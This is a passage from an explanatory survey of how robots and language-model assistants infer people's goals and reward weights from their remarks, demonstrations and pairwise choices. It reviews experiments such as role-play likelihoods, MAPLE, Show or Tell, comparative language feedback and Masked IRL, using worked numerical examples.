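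Qiu and colleagues then trained Gemma to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. Its accuracy after five rounds rose to 76%, compared with 61% for a version trained on the correct answers. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) could read estimates of the customer's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately in the one that had imitated the ideal assistant. The version trained on correct answers held more information about the customer than it used in its recommendations.

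The household agents in *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) also learn a person's preferences from her choices, shown in a few demonstrations, but they then use those preferences to fill in what she leaves out of an instruction in a new scene.

An assistant can also ask people about their preferences. In a flight task from *Value of Information* (2026), a language model sees a customer's past choices and writes a multiple-choice question about one aspect of her preferences. Her answer describes what she prefers, so the assistant doesn't have to work out whether she was stating a preference or just pointing to a flight.

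## Using a language model to judge how likely a remark is

A computer can add up all the alternatives when the rug's owner chooses from three remarks or a mushroom guide chooses from a menu of 25, but not when people speak freely. Any fixed list, such as the one Lin and colleagues used for flights, leaves out nearly all the sentences people use.

A language model can give the probability of a remark without listing the alternatives and summing over them. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of a remark's words, each given the words before it, gives the probability of the whole remark. At each step the probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so the probabilities of all possible remarks do too.

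### A model that plays the speaker

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, turned these probabilities into a likelihood, in work they first presented at a workshop in 2024. They prompt a language model to role-play as a person with a particular goal. The robot then looks up the probability that the model, in that role, would give to the words the real person said. It does this for each goal on its list and applies Bayes' rule:

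P(g | u) ∝ π(u | g) × P(g)

Here g is a goal in plain words, such as "I want cocoa", u is the remark, and π(u | g) is the probability the language model gives the remark when it plays someone with that goal. Ma and colleagues also divide π by its sum over the goals and call the result the likelihood. A true likelihood sums to one over the remarks instead, but the posterior is the same because they divide every goal's probability by the same number.

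Suppose the robot considers cocoa and noodles equally likely, and the person says, "I'd like something sweet." Assume that the first three words are equally probable from either person, so only the last one matters. If the model gives "sweet" a probability of 0.20 for the person who wants cocoa and 0.01 for the one who wants noodles (both figures are invented), the posterior for cocoa is

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) = 95%

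The remaining 0.80 for the person who wants cocoa goes to alternative words, such as "warm" or "chocolatey". If the model gave "warm" nearly all of the probability for her, "sweet" would get less and would be weaker evidence for cocoa.

With a language model, nobody has to choose β. Ma and colleagues object to Boltzmann choice because real people can be biased, short-sighted or unaware of what they want, and a language model has at least learned from text that real people wrote. But long remarks can make the robot overconfident. If every word of a 40-word remark is 5% more probable under one goal than another, perhaps only because of a difference in style, the whole remark is 1.05⁴⁰, or about 7, times as probable under that goal.

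### Goals that nobody listed

The robot still needs a list of goals, and nobody can write out all of those either. Ma and colleagues start with a single entry, the "Unspecified Goal". For this entry, the prompt instructs the model to play a person but doesn't specify what she wants. If this entry is the most likely, none of the listed goals explains the remark well, and the robot uses a language model to propose new ones.

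The table continues the example with more invented probabilities. "Sweet" and "refreshing" are two possible first remarks, and the robot starts from equal probabilities each time.

| Goal | Probability of "sweet" | Posterior | Probability of "refreshing" | Posterior | Posterior after adding lemonade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocoa | 0.20 | 77% | 0.01 | 22% | 3% |
| Noodles | 0.01 | 4% | 0.005 | 11% | 2% |
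| Unspecified | 0.05 | 19% | 0.03 | 67% | 10% |
| Lemonade | – | – | 0.25 | – | 85% |

The robot can go ahead with cocoa after the remark "sweet", but after "refreshing" it first has to add a goal such as lemonade. In every round it also removes goals that a language model rates as irrelevant and those that have been the least likely for several rounds. It then recalculates the probabilities and plans its actions around the few most likely goals. If the Unspecified Goal is still the most likely, the robot keeps talking without acting.

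This is an explicit belief that a person can read, but it concerns goals, not weights. The list can include both "I want a cheap cake" and "I want an organic cake", but it doesn't show how much extra the shopper would pay for organic flour.

### The grocery and household tests

Ma and colleagues first tested the likelihood alone, on multiple-choice science questions. They had a language model rephrase each of the five answers four times, then treated the 20 rephrasings as the possible goals and the original wording of the correct answer as the remark. The top-ranked goal was a rephrasing of the correct answer 94.4% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3, and 88.3% with a 70-billion-parameter version. Adding the Unspecified Goal lowered these to 93.2% and 86.4%. The test mostly shows that the method can match a sentence to its paraphrase, which is much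 easier than working out what a shopper wants from a hint. The results also give no reason to assume that a larger model plays the speaker better.

The next tests were whole conversations of up to 20 rounds. In the grocery test, the robot searched a shop's inventory and filled a basket for each of ten shoppers, including one with a gluten allergy who wanted a chocolate cake. In AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms, it did five chores, such as moving valuables into a safe. The smaller Llama model supplied the likelihoods, because closed models don't provide the probability of arbitrary text. GPT-4o-mini planned the actions and simulated the people.

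Ma and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced versions. One kept the list of goals but asked a language model to pick the most likely one instead of calculating likelihoods. The other had no goals and planned from the conversation alone. Human raters and a language model scored how well the final basket or actions suited the person.

The full system clearly beat the version without likelihoods in both tests, in both the human and the language model ratings. It beat the version without goals only in the language model's ratings for the grocery test. The human ratings showed no significant difference between those two versions in either test.

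If a robot keeps a list of goals, calculating likelihoods ranks them better than asking for a favourite. The experiment doesn't show that the robot needs the list. It was also small, with one conversation per person and 13 human evaluations for groceries and 19 for chores. The speakers were language models, so likelihoods from another language model may have fit their remarks better than they would fit those of real shoppers.

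### From role play to a tournament

The follow-up, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), replaces the role-play likelihood with a tournament between sets of goals. In each match, a language model is given the conversation and two sets, and picks the more likely one. The robot describes each set's true win rate with a Beta distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a rate, and acts on sets whose distributions have a high average and a low variance.

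This works with closed models, but a win rate is not the probability that a goal is right. If goal A beats B and C, and B beats C, the win rates are 100%, 50% and 0%, which add up to 150%. The robot also no longer estimates how likely the person was to say what she said, so anything it learns from her choice of words has to come from the language model's overall judgement.

On 30 of the multiple-choice questions, the tournament always found the right goal when it was on the list, while asking a language model directly for the most likely goal succeeded 59% to 63% of the time. When a language model had to propose the candidate goals from the question alone, the tournament's success rate fell to 33%, about the same as every other method. The difficulty was getting the right goal onto the list, a problem that even a robot with a perfect likelihood would have.

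### MAPLE: from words straight to weights

Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2025), in *MAPLE*, keep an explicit belief about the weights of a reward function. In their main example, a route planner scores routes on ten features, including safety, scenery and driving time. The user describes what she wants, then answers questions about which of two routes is better, and can add an explanation. The planner's belief is

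P(θ | rankings, remarks) ∝ P(rankings | θ) × P_LM(θ | remarks)

The first factor is Boltzmann choice between two trajectories. For the second, a language model reads all the remarks and proposes a list of weights, several times with some randomness. A candidate θ gets more probability the closer it is, on average, to these proposals.

In MAPLE, the language model therefore supplies the probability of the weights given the remark, instead of the probability of the remark given the weights. MAPLE has no speaker model and does not consider what else the user could have said. If nearly every user asks for a "safe" route, a speaker model can treat the word as weak evidence, but MAPLE can do so only if the language model accounts for how common the word is when it proposes weights.

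Mahmud and colleagues compared MAPLE with a method that used only the rankings. They simulated users whose instructions came from 50 templates in everyday language. The table gives the results after five pieces of feedback, for routes and a robot in a small simulated home. Accuracy is the share of new pairs ranked correctly, and extra cost is how much worse the resulting behaviour was than the best possible under the true weights.

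| Method | Accuracy, routes | Extra cost, routes | Accuracy, home | Extra cost, home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings only | 79% | 0.66 | 82% | 1.40 |
| MAPLE with Mistral 7B | 85% | 0.34 | 92% | 0.67 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o | 88% | 0.22 | 87% | 0.89 |
| MAPLE with GPT-4o-mini | 87% | 0.29 | 83% | 3.90 |

The remarks helped in every case except GPT-4o-mini in the home, where accuracy was slightly better than with rankings alone but the extra cost was almost three times as high. Mahmud and colleagues found that the weights it generated for certain instructions were badly wrong, and five rankings weren't enough to correct them.

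The advantage shrank as the number of rankings grew, much as it did for words over choices in FlightPref. The direction of the estimated weights hardly changed after the first remarks. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the rankings mainly adjusted the size of the weights. If so, the rankings gave the planner little information about which routes the user preferred, because that depends only on the direction of the weights.

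### Choosing a question that the person can answer

MAPLE chooses its next question in two steps. It first gives each pair of routes a score:

score = average over θ of [1 − P(the likelier answer | θ)]

It then goes down the highest-scoring pairs and shows each to a language model, along with the user's remarks about which earlier questions were difficult. It asks the user the first question the model rates as answerable.

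As printed, the score favors the wrong questions. Suppose two candidate reward functions are equally likely, and for one pair of routes the first predicts A with probability 0.98 while the second predicts B with probability 0.98. The answer would nearly settle which candidate is right, and the expected information gain is 0.86 bits. But the more likely answer has a probability of 0.98 under each candidate, so the score is 0.02. A question comparing two identical routes gets the maximum score of 0.5, although its answer would reveal nothing. Averaging the predictions before picking the more likely answer would not fix this, because both questions would then score 0.5.

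The experiments fit this analysis. In the routing task, the simulated user could answer about 64% of all questions but only 43% of those the score selected. She couldn't answer when the routes were too similar on the features she cared about most. Screening by Gemini 1.5 Pro raised the 43% to 58%. In the home, where she could answer only about 20% of the selected questions, screening added just two or three answers over 30 questions.

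Screening also needs a capable model. Mahmud and colleagues proved that, if the planner can screen enough candidates, screening helps only if the model's probability of approving an answerable question and its probability of rejecting an unanswerable one add up to more than 1. The sum is exactly 1 for a coin flip, and on routes it was 0.95 for Mistral 7B and 1.34 for Gemini.

### Training on comments without a belief

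In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) use people's comments to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. A version of GPT-3 writes a summary, and a person comments on its most important shortcoming. The model writes five revisions in response to the comment and scores how well each one addresses it. The researchers then train GPT-3 to produce the best-scoring revision from the post alone. They call this imitation learning from language feedback, and argue that it is a form of Bayesian inference.

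Their argument starts from a target distribution over summaries:

p*(x) ∝ exp(β R(x))

Here x is a summary and R(x) is its quality, so this is Boltzmann choice again, applied to texts. Nobody can sample from p* directly, so they sample revised summaries instead. Ideally, they would weight each one by p*(x) / q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the whole procedure of commenting and revising produces x. In an appendix, they derive the same method as a Bayesian update of the language model, with the comments as evidence. They note that reinforcement learning from human feedback is Bayesian in the same sense.

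The method simplifies this ideal in two ways. Since q can't be calculated, the method treats it as constant, on the grounds that good feedback makes all the revisions equally good. It also lets β grow without limit, so only the best revision counts. If three revisions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, their weights with β = 10 are 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%. With the second shortcut, the first revision gets all the weight, although the second is nearly as good.

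Their own results contradict the first assumption, because the revisions were not equally good:

| Revised summary | Preferred to the original | Fixed the comment's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Without the comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| With the comment, picked at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| With the comment, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |

The first row also shows that much of the improvement came from simply rewriting the summary.

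The argument is a reasonable description of the target, but that target is a distribution over good summaries, not over reward functions. The method never calculates how likely the person was to write her comment if she valued, say, brevity over detail, and it keeps no explicit probabilities for what she values. GPT-3 stores what it learns from the comments in its parameters, so a designer can't look up the system's probability that readers want shorter summaries, or use that uncertainty to choose the next question.

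Training on 5,000 comments still improved the model's summaries. People preferred them to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 22.5% for summaries from the GPT-3 version that wrote the first drafts. The figure rose to 50.8% when a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons chose the best of 64 summaries from the trained model.

### How far to trust the probabilities

When a robot gives a goal a probability of 80%, that goal should be the right one about 80% of the time. The role-play experiments don't test this, because they report only how often the robot ranked the right goal first. Later studies instead check whether a language model's beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires.

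*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) measures something very close to a role-play likelihood. In one example, the paper takes the probability that someone whose favourite author is Jane Austen would say "I prefer reading social observers", and divides it by the same probability for Shakespeare. It then measures how much the statement shifts the model's odds between the two authors. Under Bayes' rule, the shift equals the ratio.

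The correlation between the two was stronger in larger models, at 0.66 for a Llama 3 model with about 1 billion parameters and 0.74 for one with 8 billion. But every model changed its odds too little. On a logarithmic scale, the 8-billion-parameter model shifted them by about 46% of what its own likelihoods implied. With the same shortfall, a ratio of 20 to 1 in the cocoa example would act like about 4 to 1, and the posterior would be 80% instead of 95%.

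A designer can therefore reach quite different beliefs with the same model, depending on whether they calculate with its likelihoods, as in the role-play method, or prompt it for a conclusion. The study can't show which is closer to the truth, because it compares the model with itself rather than with real speakers. Imran and colleagues suspect the gap arises partly because the models assigned much lower probabilities to the statements than to the authors' names. They tested models of up to about 15 billion parameters, all without the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the figures may not apply to current assistants.

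These problems may be worse in long conversations. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) studied language models' beliefs during strategic games, such as what kind of strategy an opponent was using. In early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs they stated in words, but their updating got worse as the games went on.

Training can improve how a language model updates its estimate of what a person wants, at least when the evidence is the person's choices. In the flight task without remarks, Tsvilodub and colleagues found that Gemma agreed with the ideal Bayesian assistant little more often than chance before training, and 84% of the time after learning to imitate it. The trained model still put more probability on its top choice than the ideal assistant did. When they altered the trained model's internal state to impose a preference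 about one feature of the flights, its recommendations largely changed to match. The same intervention barely worked on the version trained on correct answers.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to write its belief down before acting on it. For film recommendations, the teacher is a Bayesian program that keeps a bell curve for each of eight weights and updates the curves from the user's choices between two films. The language model learns to write out the average weights and a score for every candidate film, then to recommend the film with the highest score. A user could read the weights and object to one in her own words, but the program would have no likelihood for her remark, because it has one only for choices between two films.

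## Experiments that set words against demonstrations and pairwise choices

To find out whether people teach better by speaking or by acting, researchers can have them teach the same thing and vary only the method. Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, did this with a game much like the one with coloured shapes, again with ten eight-second levels and a score shown after each. The learner gained points for circles, lost points for squares and got nothing for triangles. The best objects were pink circles for half the players and yellow circles for the other half.

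Every teacher saw how many points each object was worth, and some also saw the colours and shapes on the learner's screen. After each level, the teacher either typed messages or replayed the level while the learner watched. The replay didn't count towards the score, so teachers could have collected a bad object to show the learner it was bad, but most played as well as they could.

For comparison, some people played alone, seeing either the colours and shapes or the points themselves. The highest score was 186, the maximum possible.

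| Teaching | What the teacher saw | Games | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Points, colours and shapes | 42 | 100 |
| Chat | Points only | 39 | 59 |
| Demonstration | Points, colours and shapes | 36 | 98 |
| Demonstration | Points only | 47 | 105 |
| None, player saw colours and shapes | – | 55 | 59 |
| None, player saw the points | – | 56 | 168 |

When teachers could see what learners saw, words and demonstrations worked equally well. Hiding the colours and shapes lowered the chat pairs' scores by 41 points, and their learners did no better than people without a teacher. It did not lower the demonstration pairs' scores, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant.

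### Why words need shared names

The chat teachers' vocabulary changed along with the scores. The table shows the share of their words in each of four categories, after Sumers and colleagues removed very common words such as "the".

| Kind of word | Teacher saw colours and shapes | Teacher saw points only |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| Shapes | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Position and order, such as "bottom" or "first" | 5.3% | 19.2% |
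| Numbers | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Teachers with the full view described features, as in "pink is high positive". Teachers without it had to refer to particular objects, as in "first one was -7, the others were small amounts". To use that remark in the next level, the learner had to remember what the first object looked like and guess which of its features had made it bad.

A demonstration avoids the problem because the learner works out its features. If the teacher steers to the bottom right and picks up three objects, the learner can see that they are pink circles, even if the teacher sees only numbers. The teacher never needs to know what Φ in the reward formula contains. A remark about features works only if the teacher knows which features the learner can perceive and both use the same names for them.

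With robots, the person often perceives features that the learner lacks. An owner can see the rug, but a robot that measures only distances to obstacles might register a flat floor. It then couldn't interpret "Avoid the rug", and a demonstration would look like an unexplained detour. The experiment shows that demonstrations still work when the teacher doesn't know the learner's features, but it didn't test what happens when the learner lacks the feature that matters.

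Learners' scores were equal with a full view, but what they had learned differed. Sumers and colleagues used the objects each learner collected in the last three levels to infer how much weight the learner gave to 19 features, which covered colours, shapes and their combinations. Learners who had watched demonstrations gave more weight to circles in general. Only those taught by chat with a full view gave the best kind of circle about as much weight as players who saw the points.

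A demonstration makes it hard to recover how much each circle is worth. If a teacher collects three circles and scores 18, the learner can't tell that two were worth 8 and one was worth 2. A chat teacher can write that one kind is worth twice as much as another. But many chat teachers wrote about the most valuable circles straight away and mentioned only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

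### Harder rules favour words

Knowing roughly that circles are good was enough to score fairly well in that game. In *Show or tell?* (2023), Sumers, Ho and colleagues varied how complicated the rule was and tested learners' knowledge directly. Each object was worth +1 or −1 and was blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which made eight kinds. The easiest rule depended on one feature, such as colour. The intermediate rule combined two, as in one teacher's remark, "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes". The hardest rule used all three. After ten levels, learners stated the value of each kind or said they didn't know.

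Among the 208 pairs who finished, learners knew more when their teachers used words rather than demonstrations, and the advantage grew as the rules got harder. In Sumers and colleagues' regression, the odds of a correct answer with words were about 1.2 times those with demonstrations for the easiest rule, 2.3 times for the intermediate one and 3.6 times for the hardest.

The teacher's seven-word remark about solid pink and hollow blue shapes specifies the value of all eight kinds. Suppose instead that the teacher demonstrates the same rule, and the best corner contains only solid pink squares and solid pink triangles. The teacher plays perfectly by collecting them all, but "pink is good" and "solid is good" explain this equally well, and both are simpler than the true rule. Learners who watched demonstrations did tend to settle on simpler rules than learners taught with words, though the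 evidence for this was fairly weak (p = 0.045).

A second experiment, with 284 pairs, hid the objects' features from some teachers, as in the 2020 study. This again hurt teaching with words much more than teaching by demonstration. Learners generally picked up the easiest rule in every condition, but those taught by chat without shared features took longer and earned less. Their teachers also wrote more than the other chat teachers. One listed the value of every object in every level, which shows that words could have conveyed everything the learner needed, though this took a lot of typing.

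Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score for the level, and hiding the features made no significant difference to how often teachers did so. At intermediate difficulty, teachers found demonstrating easy, but their learners found the task hard. When teachers used words, both they and their learners found it easy if they shared the features and hard if they didn't.

A robot that learns from demonstrations therefore does most of the inference. Its owner probably wouldn't find demonstrating as easy as these teachers did, because they only had to steer an avatar around a screen, and guiding a robot arm with six joints takes more skill.

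The experiments also allowed only one-way communication, so learners couldn't ask what "the first one" referred to or agree on a name for it. And all the rules were easy to put into words once the teacher could see the features. Sumers and colleagues point out that demonstrations are common in teaching dance, cooking and sport, even though those fields have large vocabularies. An owner might find it easier to show a robot how to carry a full cup than to explain how.

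### Agents that start without a language

Human teachers also have the advantage of a language that already contains words such as "pink" and "square". Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023), in *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, removed this advantage by training pairs of neural networks that had to develop their own signals. In each game, a student network had to pick the best of three objects, whose values depended on their colour and shape. A teacher network was given the value of every colour and shape but not the three objects the student would choose from.

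Teachers in the language condition could send up to ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80, none of which meant anything at the start. Teachers in the demonstration condition sent two examples, each showing three objects and the teacher's pick. Yu and colleagues made the game harder by increasing the colours and shapes from three each to six each. They then tested the pairs on reward functions not used in training.

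Demonstrations worked better than language in the game with three colours and three shapes, but language worked better when there were more of each. Performance with language stayed fairly level, apart from a small drop in the hardest game, while performance with demonstrations kept falling.

Yu and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible demonstrations grows much faster than the number of general facts worth stating. From the easiest game to the hardest, the number of colours and shapes to describe rises from 6 to 12, while the number of possible sets of three objects rises from 84 to 7,140 and the number of possible reward functions from 36 to 518,400.

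Counting bits leads to a similar conclusion. A demonstration shows which of three objects is best, so two demonstrations, taken at face value, provide at most 2 × log₂ 3, or about 3.2 bits. Singling out one reward function takes 5.2 bits in the easiest game and 19 in the hardest. Anything beyond 3.2 bits has to come from the teacher's choice of examples. Ten symbols from a vocabulary of 80 can carry about 63 bits, so teachers who used language could convey far more information. This difference in capacity can't be the whole explanation, though, because Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with other message lengths and other numbers of demonstrations.

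The advantage of demonstrations in the easiest game may be partly due to how the networks were trained. The game had only 36 possible reward functions, and the networks practised on about 29 of them (80%). Language and demonstrations worked about equally well on these, and language did worse only on new ones. People teaching the easiest rule in the 2023 experiment already had a language, and they did at least as well with words as with demonstrations. A household robot with a language model also starts with a vocabulary, so the advantage of demonstrations on easy tasks may not apply to it.

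Language also worked better than demonstrations when teachers had trained on only 5% of the possible reward functions. Students who received messages did well above chance, while those who received demonstrations did no better than chance. In the run that Yu and colleagues analysed in detail, the language teacher used only two different messages, so each must have stood for a broad pattern, roughly that certain colours and shapes tend to be good.

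### "Move farther from the stove"

Demonstrating is hard with a real robot arm, so many systems instead ask people to choose the better of two recorded trajectories. *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* replaces this choice with a comparative remark. The person watches one trajectory and types how it should change, for example "move farther from the stove".

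The robot needs a grounding to use such remarks, and the researchers built one from examples. Each example contains two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence describing how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't express a preference, so "Move faster" is a correct label whenever B is faster, even if everyone prefers a slow robot. The designer can therefore collect the examples once and use the resulting grounding for every owner.

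One neural network turns each trajectory into a vector, φ, and the language encoder T5 turns the sentence into a vector, ψ, of the same size. The model then calculates the probability that the sentence fits the change from A to B:

P(sentence fits) = 1 / [1 + exp(−ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))]

The dot product is large and positive when the sentence's vector points the same way as the change between the trajectories. Training adjusts the vectors to raise this probability for the examples, so the vector for "move faster" comes to point from slow trajectories towards fast ones. In two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and pressing a button, the dot product had the right sign for 85% and 83% of new examples. When the researchers trained only the trajectory network and left T5 unchanged, the figures were 76% and 73%.

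The shared space lets the robot add a remark to a trajectory. If φ is the trajectory the person watched, φ + ψ stands for an imaginary trajectory with the requested change. The robot can look for a real trajectory in that direction and show it next. In simulations this improved the trajectory but didn't reach the best possible one. The method doesn't use earlier remarks, so it can cycle between fairly good trajectories. Learning a reward function avoids this by using all the remarks together.

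The robot treats each remark as the answer to two kinds of comparison. In the first, the person prefers the changed trajectory, φ + ψ, to the one she watched, φ. In the second, she prefers the change she asked for to others she could have asked for. The robot draws other remarks from a stored list, adds each one's vector ψ′ to φ, and assumes that φ + ψ is better than φ + ψ′. Jeon and colleagues' formula sums over all such alternatives, but the robot compares them with the actual remark one at a time. It applies the Boltzmann formula for pairwise choices to both kinds of comparison, and its reward function is a neural network that scores vectors. In simulations, training with both kinds worked better than training with either alone.

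### More than one bit

A pairwise choice provides at most 1 bit of information, but a remark can provide more because a person can make many different ones. Suppose a person can make one of six remarks, asking the robot to move faster, slower, higher, lower, closer to the stove, or farther from it. If all six are equally likely beforehand, and a person with a given reward function would always make the same one, then "move farther from the stove" provides log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

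One of these bits is the direction, that she wants more distance from the stove, not less. The comparison with the trajectory she watched captures this. The other 1.58 bits come from her mentioning the stove rather than speed or height, which suggests that distance most needs to change. Only the comparison with other remarks captures that, so a robot that left it out would lose more than half of the information in this example.

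Both limits assume a person who never makes mistakes, so real remarks and choices provide less. The shared space also loses some of a remark's information about degree, because training keeps the length of every sentence's vector close to 1. As a result, "slightly faster" and "much faster" move the imaginary trajectory about equally far. Training also keeps trajectory vectors no longer than about 1, so adding a remark's vector to a trajectory's can easily produce a point beyond any trajectory the robot has seen.

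### Ten people, a spoon and a pan

To compare remarks with pairwise choices, the researchers asked ten people to teach a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. The arm had to take a spoon from a hook without passing over a pan on the stove. Each person gave feedback 20 times with each method, and half started with remarks and half with pairwise choices. After every five pieces of feedback, they watched the trajectory the robot currently rated best and scored it from 1 to 5.

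In the survey afterwards, the language method scored 23.9% higher on average than pairwise choices. Participants answered questions about how quickly the robot adapted, how its learning affected the interaction, whether they noticed it learning and how much they trusted it, so this figure measures their impressions of the process. The scores for the trajectories are better evidence about the learned reward. These were also statistically significantly higher with language over the whole session, although they dipped between the fifth and tenth remarks.

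Each piece of language feedback took 11.3% less time, including typing. People watched one trajectory instead of two, so typing probably used up much of the time they saved, and speaking might save more. Their opinions of the two methods differed by question:

| Satisfied with the method's... | Remarks | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Time efficiency | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Adaptability | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
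| Convenience | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Pairwise choices kept an advantage in convenience, presumably because picking one of two recordings takes less thought than putting a complaint into words.

The journal version, *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025), appeared online in November 2025. It reports the same 23.9% and 11.3% from the same ten people, so the figures still rest on one small study. It adds that these people had earlier taken part in another experiment with the robot, which may have biased the results. They had given feedback only in words in that experiment, so all of them had practised making remarks before the comparison began. On average, they rated their own experience of machine learning at 4.1 out of 5.

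The main addition is a way to choose which trajectory to show next. It needs a speaker model, and Hirota and colleagues use

P(remark | trajectory, reward function) ∝ ψ · (φ* − φ)

where φ* is the vector of the person's favourite trajectory. A remark is more likely the more directly it points from what the robot did towards what the person wants. As printed, the formula gives remarks that point the wrong way a negative value, which can't be a probability, so it needs a further rule to exclude them. An exponential, as in Boltzmann choice, would have avoided this.

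The robot then shows the trajectory with the highest expected information gain. This favours trajectories for which the robot can't yet predict the person's remark, but could if it knew their reward function.

In simulations, choosing trajectories this way led to faster learning than showing them at random. With ten new people and the real arm, the survey scores were 8.31% higher on average, but the scores for the robot's best trajectories did not improve significantly. Hirota and colleagues attribute this to having only 32 trajectories, so 20 random picks would have included many of the useful ones.

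The kitchen study also made it easy for participants to use words the robot knew. The training sentences covered three features: speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. The instructions gave an example remark for each, such as "avoid the pan better". Like the chat teachers who could see the learner's colours and shapes, participants therefore had a guide to what the learner could understand. Hirota and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited to objects from its training data, and that people often make vaguer remarks, such as "Be careful around that stove." This names the stove but leaves open whether the robot should keep its distance, slow down or do both.

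## A demonstration with a sentence: which features matter

A robot has to guess what to do from a vague remark, and which object the person had in mind from a demonstration. Several recent systems therefore take both a sentence and a demonstration as input.

### Three explanations for one detour

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug across a table with a laptop on it. The robot would have moved in a straight line, but the owner guides the arm along a curve.

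| Path | Distance from the laptop | Distance from the table edge | Height above the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10 cm | 40 cm | 30 cm |
| Demonstrated | 30 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm |

She may want the mug away from the laptop, near the edge or low. If each of these rules gives one point per 10 cm in the right direction, her path scores 2 points more than the straight path under each rule. If the straight path is the only alternative and β = 1, Boltzmann choice gives her path a probability of 88% under all three rules, so the demonstration doesn't help the robot choose between them, even if she repeats it.

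Mixtures of the rules fit too. If a, b and c are the weights on laptop distance, edge distance and height, in units of 10 cm, her path beats the straight one by

2a − 2b − 2c

Infinitely many combinations of weights have the same value of a − b − c, and they all explain her path equally well. The differences between them matter once somebody moves the laptop to the edge of the table, because a robot that has learned to stay near the edge will then carry the mug over the laptop.

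If the owner adds "Stay away from the laptop", the robot can set b and c to zero. Her path then scores 2a higher than the straight one, so it is 88% likely if a = 1 and 12% likely if a = −1. The demonstration can also clarify the sentence. "Stay away" on its own could refer to the laptop, the edge or the tabletop, but her path kept a greater distance only from the laptop.

### Masked IRL

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) builds both kinds of help into inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It represents each moment with 19 numbers, which cover the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of a person, a laptop and a table. The language model GPT-4o reads the sentence and produces a mask, a list that marks each number 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't. For "Stay away from the laptop", a good mask keeps the positions of the hand and the laptop.

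In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and Li (2024) had already used sentences to hide irrelevant details from a robot, but that robot learned to imitate actions rather than learning a reward function. Abi Nader and colleagues combine words with pushes instead of demonstrations.

The simplest way to apply a mask is to replace every irrelevant number with zero. But if the language model makes a mistake, the reward function then loses something it needs. Hwang and colleagues instead train a neural network to ignore the irrelevant numbers, by minimising

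loss = L_IRL + λ × L_mask

L_IRL uses the Boltzmann formula for demonstrations to measure how badly the reward function explains them. To compute L_mask, the training program adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant number at a time and measures how much the reward changes. λ determines how heavily these changes count.

Suppose the robot's inputs are the three measurements in the table and the mask keeps only laptop distance. If a reward function gives height a weight of −1, disturbing the height changes the reward by 0.5 on average, which adds a penalty of 0.5λ at every moment. A reward function that uses only laptop distance incurs no penalty. Both functions fit the demonstration equally well, so training favours the second.

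When a sentence is unclear, the language model GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points, then completes the sentence to explain the difference. For example, it turns "Stay away" into "Stay away from the laptop". If two completions fit, the system trains on both.

The reward network also receives the sentence itself, because "Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" should produce the same mask.

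### Tests with a mug, a table and a laptop

The simulated people in the tests could care about five things: the mug's tilt and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. Each had a weight of 1, −1 or 0, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the all-zero case. The researchers trained the network on 40 preferences and then adapted it to 30 new ones, with ten demonstrations for each. They measured how often it ranked two new trajectories correctly.

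The main baseline was the approach of Fu and colleagues, in which the network receives the sentence but no mask. Masked IRL matched this baseline or beat it by up to 15%, whether the simulated person cared about few features or many. The baseline needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well as Masked IRL. Replacing irrelevant numbers with zero worked well when the masks were perfect, but poorly with GPT-4o's masks.

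For unclear sentences, the researchers used six simple preferences and left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). GPT-5's completions included the intended one 76.4% of the time. The researchers also checked the resulting masks:

| Sentence | Numbers kept that were relevant | Relevant numbers that were kept |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 53% | 91% |
| Completed by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |
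| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% |

Completing the sentences made the masks much more selective, but they also dropped slightly more of the relevant numbers. Dropping a relevant number is worse than keeping an irrelevant one, because training then penalises the network for using the relevant number. If the mask keeps an irrelevant number, the network can still learn from further demonstrations that it doesn't matter.

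Masked IRL with completed sentences had 21.4% higher ranking accuracy on new preferences than the baseline with incomplete sentences. The test was somewhat generous, because the researchers trained on the most accurate of five rounds of completions and GPT-5's prompt contained worked examples of both kinds of incomplete sentence.

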